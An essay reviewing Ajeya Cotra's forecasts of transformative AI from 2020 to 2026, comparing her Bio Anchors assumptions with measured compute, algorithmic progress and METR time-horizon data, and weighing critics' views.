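Cotra was also surprised that companies had not made more money from language models. She had expected assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. She took this as some evidence that the models were less capable than they seemed or that useful products were hard to build. Commenters suggested that large companies feared being embarrassed if their models said something harmful, or that products took time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

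She still rejected some ideas that often go with short timelines. She didn't expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI far more general. She gave only about a 15% chance that training the first transformative model would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that a company much smaller than the technology giants would train it.

Cotra worried about social pressure in both directions. A large revision to her timelines would make her earlier judgement look bad, so she had a reason to revise them too little. In the other direction, most of her friends expected AI soon, and this belief justified the careers that she and many of them had chosen. For two years people had told her that her timelines were too long, and hardly anyone had told her that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably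 have said so. She admitted that she was less curious about those economists' and researchers' objections than she should have been, and that she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress.

Readers noticed that her probabilities rose unevenly. She had given a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, which left only 5% for the next four years, 20% for the six after that, 15% for 2036–2040 and 10% for the whole of the 2040s. The chance per year fell to little more than 1% in the late 2020s, rose to almost 4% in the late 2030s and then dropped to 1%. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She defended the later drop by arguing that spending on AI was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades. One reader replied that nobody could be sure the slowdown would come around 2040, and that allowing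 for this uncertainty would smooth the curve. The reply is persuasive, but it mainly affects the dates after her median.

In theory, the new forecast was a reason for Open Philanthropy to move money to AI risk from other causes, such as preventing pandemics. But it made little difference, because the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked people to find and assess good grants. Cotra expected the main effect to be that she would feel less embarrassed about telling potential recruits that the problem was urgent.

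### From 2023 to the end of 2025

Cotra's later forecasts are hard to compare with these because most of them concern other events. In a LessWrong dialogue of 10 November 2023, she estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely. Her median was 13 years away, or about 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. This milestone is weaker than transformative AI, since AI could be able to do these jobs without yet making the economy grow ten times faster. But it is close to what Cotra thought in 2020 a transformative model would need to do.

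In early 2025, Cotra commented on a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He had estimated when AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they all worked ten times faster. Her dates were slightly later than his, with a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. A commenter compared these figures with her 2020 model, which had given about 5% by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031–2032, and concluded that her probabilities had risen about fivefold. The new milestone was less demanding, however, which makes the rise look too large. Another participant thought that waiting for a more demanding one would add about two years to the median. The rise also looks too small in one respect, because the 2020 model estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model, which would be before anyone finished training it.

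Cotra returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in an episode released in 2026 but apparently recorded in late 2025, while she was still a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. She expected "top-human-expert-dominating AI", Greenblatt's term for AI that does every kind of computer-based work better than the best human expert, probably in the early 2030s. This standard is much harder to meet than speeding up research, but it still measures ability rather than economic growth. She thought such systems might need only another year or two to control enough robots to build and maintain the factories that make their own chips.

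Cotra had noticed that people who agree on a date may disagree about what will happen. At a conference in 2024, a moderator asked her panel of about ten whether AI would probably be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands, but Cotra did not. Eight panelists then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she questioned some of them afterwards, they retreated to a much milder definition of human-level AI.

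### A forecasting contest

Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI could take decades to test, but she also entered a forecasting contest that had results after one year. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports 421 respondents. Cotra came third of the 413 people in the final ranking.

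Five questions were about benchmark scores, four about whether models would reach the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework, and the other two about revenue and public concern. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. She had expected the combined annual revenue rate of the leading AI companies to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She suspected the starting figure was too low, which would make her error smaller.

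She submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the ranked entrants answered after the announcement, so her result is better than her rank alone suggests. Her result is good evidence that she could forecast AI a year ahead better than most people who follow it closely. It is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of her forecasts for the 2030s, and no evidence about when AI would transform the economy.

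### Forecasts made in 2026

In *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026), Cotra argued that people should stop debating whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived and watch for a clearer milestone. The milestone she proposed was AI that could survive and keep increasing its own numbers if every human died, including by repairing the machines it ran on. She thought this plausible within five to ten years, and in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she called it more likely than not within ten years. She regarded it as a late milestone and expected policymakers to find weaker ones more useful, such as those based on how many people a population of AIs would still need.

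On 14 January she gave her probabilities for four extreme events by the end of 2026:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI research is almost fully automated | 10% |
| AI outperforms the best human experts in every field | 5% |
| AI could survive without humans | 2.5% |
| Humans permanently lose control of a population of AIs | 0.5% |

For the first, she imagined the leading AI company dismissing all its technical staff and slowing by less than 25%. That is weaker than transformative AI, but it is roughly the event she had argued in 2022 would lead to it. The other three mostly depended on the first happening by the middle of the year. She thought "most likely nothing too crazy" would happen by December.

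She also forecast that the three companies' revenue rate would reach $110 billion and that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169. She was about 80% confident that AI could solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and about as confident that it could not write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal.

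Cotra revised one of these forecasts in less than two months. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI can do on its own, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. The longest time horizon in January was about five hours, and Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 by the end of the year. In February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected an error in its modelling and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. By 5 March Cotra had joined METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

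She traced the mistake partly to the trend she had used. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and she had added a little in case progress was speeding up. The pace since 2024, a doubling every four months, would have given 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that she should have relied more on the most recent year.

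Cotra also questioned whether the measure would still make sense for very long tasks. One person has to keep a whole one-hour debugging task in mind, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects can be divided this way, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep going indefinitely, with some of them managing the others. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

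Other forecasters had told Cotra that a 10% chance of automated AI research by December was too high. She kept that estimate in March, although she thought automation was much more likely within three to five years. AI still seemed worse than people at judging which research to pursue, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out automation soon.

On 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. She was relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the assessment's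 central estimate as about twice the historical pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old pace, and Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the parts that Anthropic removed.

Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence goes far beyond the automated research she had given a 10% chance in March, but this is a conditional projection, not her new median. It depends on each improvement in AI speeding up the next, which the commenter who pointed to limited computation had doubted in 2022.

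## How the forecasts compare with events

It is too early to score Cotra's probabilities for 2036 or her 2020 median of about 2050. But her model also relied on forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and researchers have since measured all three. In 2025 John Crox compared such measurements with the assumptions in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied that comparison to Cotra's own report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that most of her assumptions had held up, and that one bad input was the main reason her dates were about 20 years too late.

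### Spending, chips and algorithms

Cotra expected the cost of the largest training runs to rise from $1–10 million to $1–10 billion within a few years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which would turn $1–10 million into about $0.5–5 billion in five years, close to her forecast. She expected growth to slow afterwards, but Epoch AI thinks the current trends will continue through 2030.

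She was also nearly right about hardware. She assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 1.5 times a year since 2023.

Algorithmic progress was much faster than Cotra assumed. Under her assumptions, the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which Alexander expresses as 30% progress a year. The measured factor was about 3, or 200% a year.

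"Effective compute" is computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. He puts the distance to human-level AI at about 12 orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. But he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in computation alone, so the forecast figure may be a mistake. Crox put the growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year and the measured growth at 12 times. The same distance would take about 30 years at the first of these rates and 11 at the second. Cotra's long-run assumptions also imply growth of about 2.5 times a year, and 30 years from 2020 is 2050, which was her median at the time.

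The table shows how many years it takes to gain 12 orders of magnitude under each combination of assumptions.

| | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation grows 1.9 times a year (Cotra's long-run assumption) | 31 years | 16 years |
| Computation grows 3.6 times a year (measured) | 18 years | 12 years |

Correcting either input alone cuts the wait by 40–50%. Alexander blames the estimate of algorithmic progress because Cotra's spending forecast has been accurate so far. But the 12-year figure also requires computation to keep growing at its recent pace until 2032, which Cotra did not expect.

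### Why she underestimated algorithmic progress

Cotra's main source was the 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition. Researchers retrained six systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task, because researchers have already found most of the improvements that help with easy ones. Cotra had worried instead that such benchmarks exaggerate progress, so she assumed a slower rate. This adjustment accounts for less than half of the error, because even before it, the rate was one halving every 16 months, or 0.75 a year, and the measured rate is about 1.6 a year.

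That measured rate is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, in which the computation requirement halves every six, seven and a half, and eight months. The estimates are close but measure different things. The eight-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate for training. The six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The seven-and-a-half-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the cost of running models after training. They took the fall in prices for models that anyone can download, where competition should keep profits low, and divided it by the fall in hardware prices. Training and running costs can move in different directions, since a company may train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

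Crox noted that Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. For a pessimistic scenario, he cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year. Combined with computation growing 3.6-fold a year, that would still close Alexander's gap in about 16 years, by 2036.

### Davidson's model with new numbers

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He then simulated how AI that does part of the research speeds up the rest. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

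Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own account gives less support to the idea that one input explains the error. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved the date for full automation only from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach roughly 2030, Crox also lowered the computation required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He admitted that this figure was hard to support with data. About half of the revision therefore comes from measured growth and half from his judgement of what AI could do.

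### Do METR's time horizons test the anchors?

Alexander also uses METR's time horizons to judge Cotra's anchors. AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was approaching tasks that take a day. He rules out the "seconds" anchor because such systems exist and have not transformed the world. He doubts the "years" anchor because most human projects are shorter or can be split into parts.

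This argument is mistaken because METR's horizon and Cotra's effective horizon are different quantities. METR's describes the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes how often a model gets feedback in training. A language model that gets feedback on every word may learn to write a program that takes a person a day, so a long METR horizon is compatible with a short effective horizon. If anything, a long METR horizon suggests that short-horizon training works better than Cotra feared.

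A rough calculation tests the anchors more directly. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has since grown about 10,000-fold, to 10²⁷. Six years of threefold algorithmic progress multiplies this by about 700, so today's largest runs are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. They have therefore passed the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, without making the world economy grow ten times faster. The median of her short-horizon anchor, 10³¹, is still about 14 times larger. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, training runs would reach it in a little over a year. The anchor covers a wide range, so passing its median without a transformation would weaken it but not refute it.

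### From benchmarks to real work

In the interview, Cotra expected transformative AI to arrive gradually, with large changes before it fully arrived. AI research is the best place to check this, since she later argued that automating it would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, and that some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI a day.

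A doubling in seven months is fast, but it fits her picture of a rising tide better than a sudden jump. Benchmark results can also run far ahead of ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's software tasks in February, at a similar success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the lengths of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations of METR's results gave lengths 33 times greater than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times greater than Google's. The size of this gap is doubtful, because other people inferred the extrapolated lengths from general capability scores rather than METR measuring them, and because researchers may give their agents unusually messy tasks. OpenAI's own figures are still enough to show that there is a gap.

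One reason for the gap is that developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills might not have sped up as much. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

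The longest horizons are uncertain even for software. Cotra pointed out in March that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, even though it covers only software engineering.

Two smaller tests covered work outside the usual benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up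 of 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 was only months older, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result.

Cotra also expected AI safety to become a major political issue. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. This is good evidence that the subject now matters to leaders in the industry, but weaker evidence that it matters to voters and legislators.

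### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought Cotra's method could not work because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and people could by 1920, for example, but this did not happen through a steady fall in the cost of flight. Alexander replied that no such break had occurred in AI and that more computation had kept producing better models in a fairly predictable way.

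The closest thing to a break came in September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Cotra's inputs did not include the computation models use to answer, so Yudkowsky was partly right that she would miss something, but reasoning models were far from a new paradigm.

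His argument for earlier dates has held up better. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first, so AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly. Alexander considers this basically correct, although existing methods turned out to be the faster route.

Yudkowsky later complained that the report had misled Open Philanthropy. Working on it did make Cotra's expectations more conservative. But the foundation's decisions depended mainly on the chance that transformative AI would arrive early. Her best-guess settings put that chance at 18% by 2036, well above the 10% estimate that had already led the foundation to prioritize AI. By 2022, a shortage of people to find and assess grants limited its AI spending more than her median date did.

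The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law would continue, since computation would eventually become cheap enough even to repeat evolution. Alexander rejects this because the model is still useful for calculating when that would happen. He accepts nostalgebraist's broader complaint that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs, and he accepts that Cotra had studied one of these, algorithmic progress, very little. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress only in passing.

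Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made the most useful criticism. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and hardware prices, which made her forecast overconfident. At her long-run rate of growth in computation, gaining 12 orders of magnitude takes 31 years if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, but 16 years if they improve by a factor of 3. Using ranges would have raised the chance of early arrival, which Cotra put at only 8% by 2030, and shown her which input most needed more research.

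Some of Alexander's readers suspected social pressure instead. They thought that if a faster rate of algorithmic progress had produced a startling date, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of its kind and had little freedom to choose another number. Yet in 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier without relying on a faster rate. The model therefore left enough room for judgement that the readers could be right, but this isn't evidence that they are.

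### The case for a slow transformation

Someone can accept most of these measurements and still expect the economy to take decades to change. Cotra's definition requires the world economy to grow ten times faster, and an AI that can do a job doesn't speed up growth until people use it. Crox acknowledged that Davidson's model leaves out this delay. Drug trials take time however clever the researchers are, robots and factories have to be built, and regulators may intervene.

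The growth in computation also has a limit. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a run will go from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years. Crox expected shortages of money and energy to slow the trend after about 2030. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It also expects this growth to slow, because companies have been rapidly increasing the small share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and doing so will add less growth once the share is large.

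A slow transformation is therefore possible even within Cotra's model. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10³³ FLOP by 2030. If growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would reach the median of her long-horizon anchor in about 2042 and the median of her evolution anchor in about 2049. The main reply, from Davidson, is that AI that does much of the research could keep algorithms improving quickly after spending slows. That depends on whether AI becomes good at choosing what to research, which it is still weak at in METR's tests.
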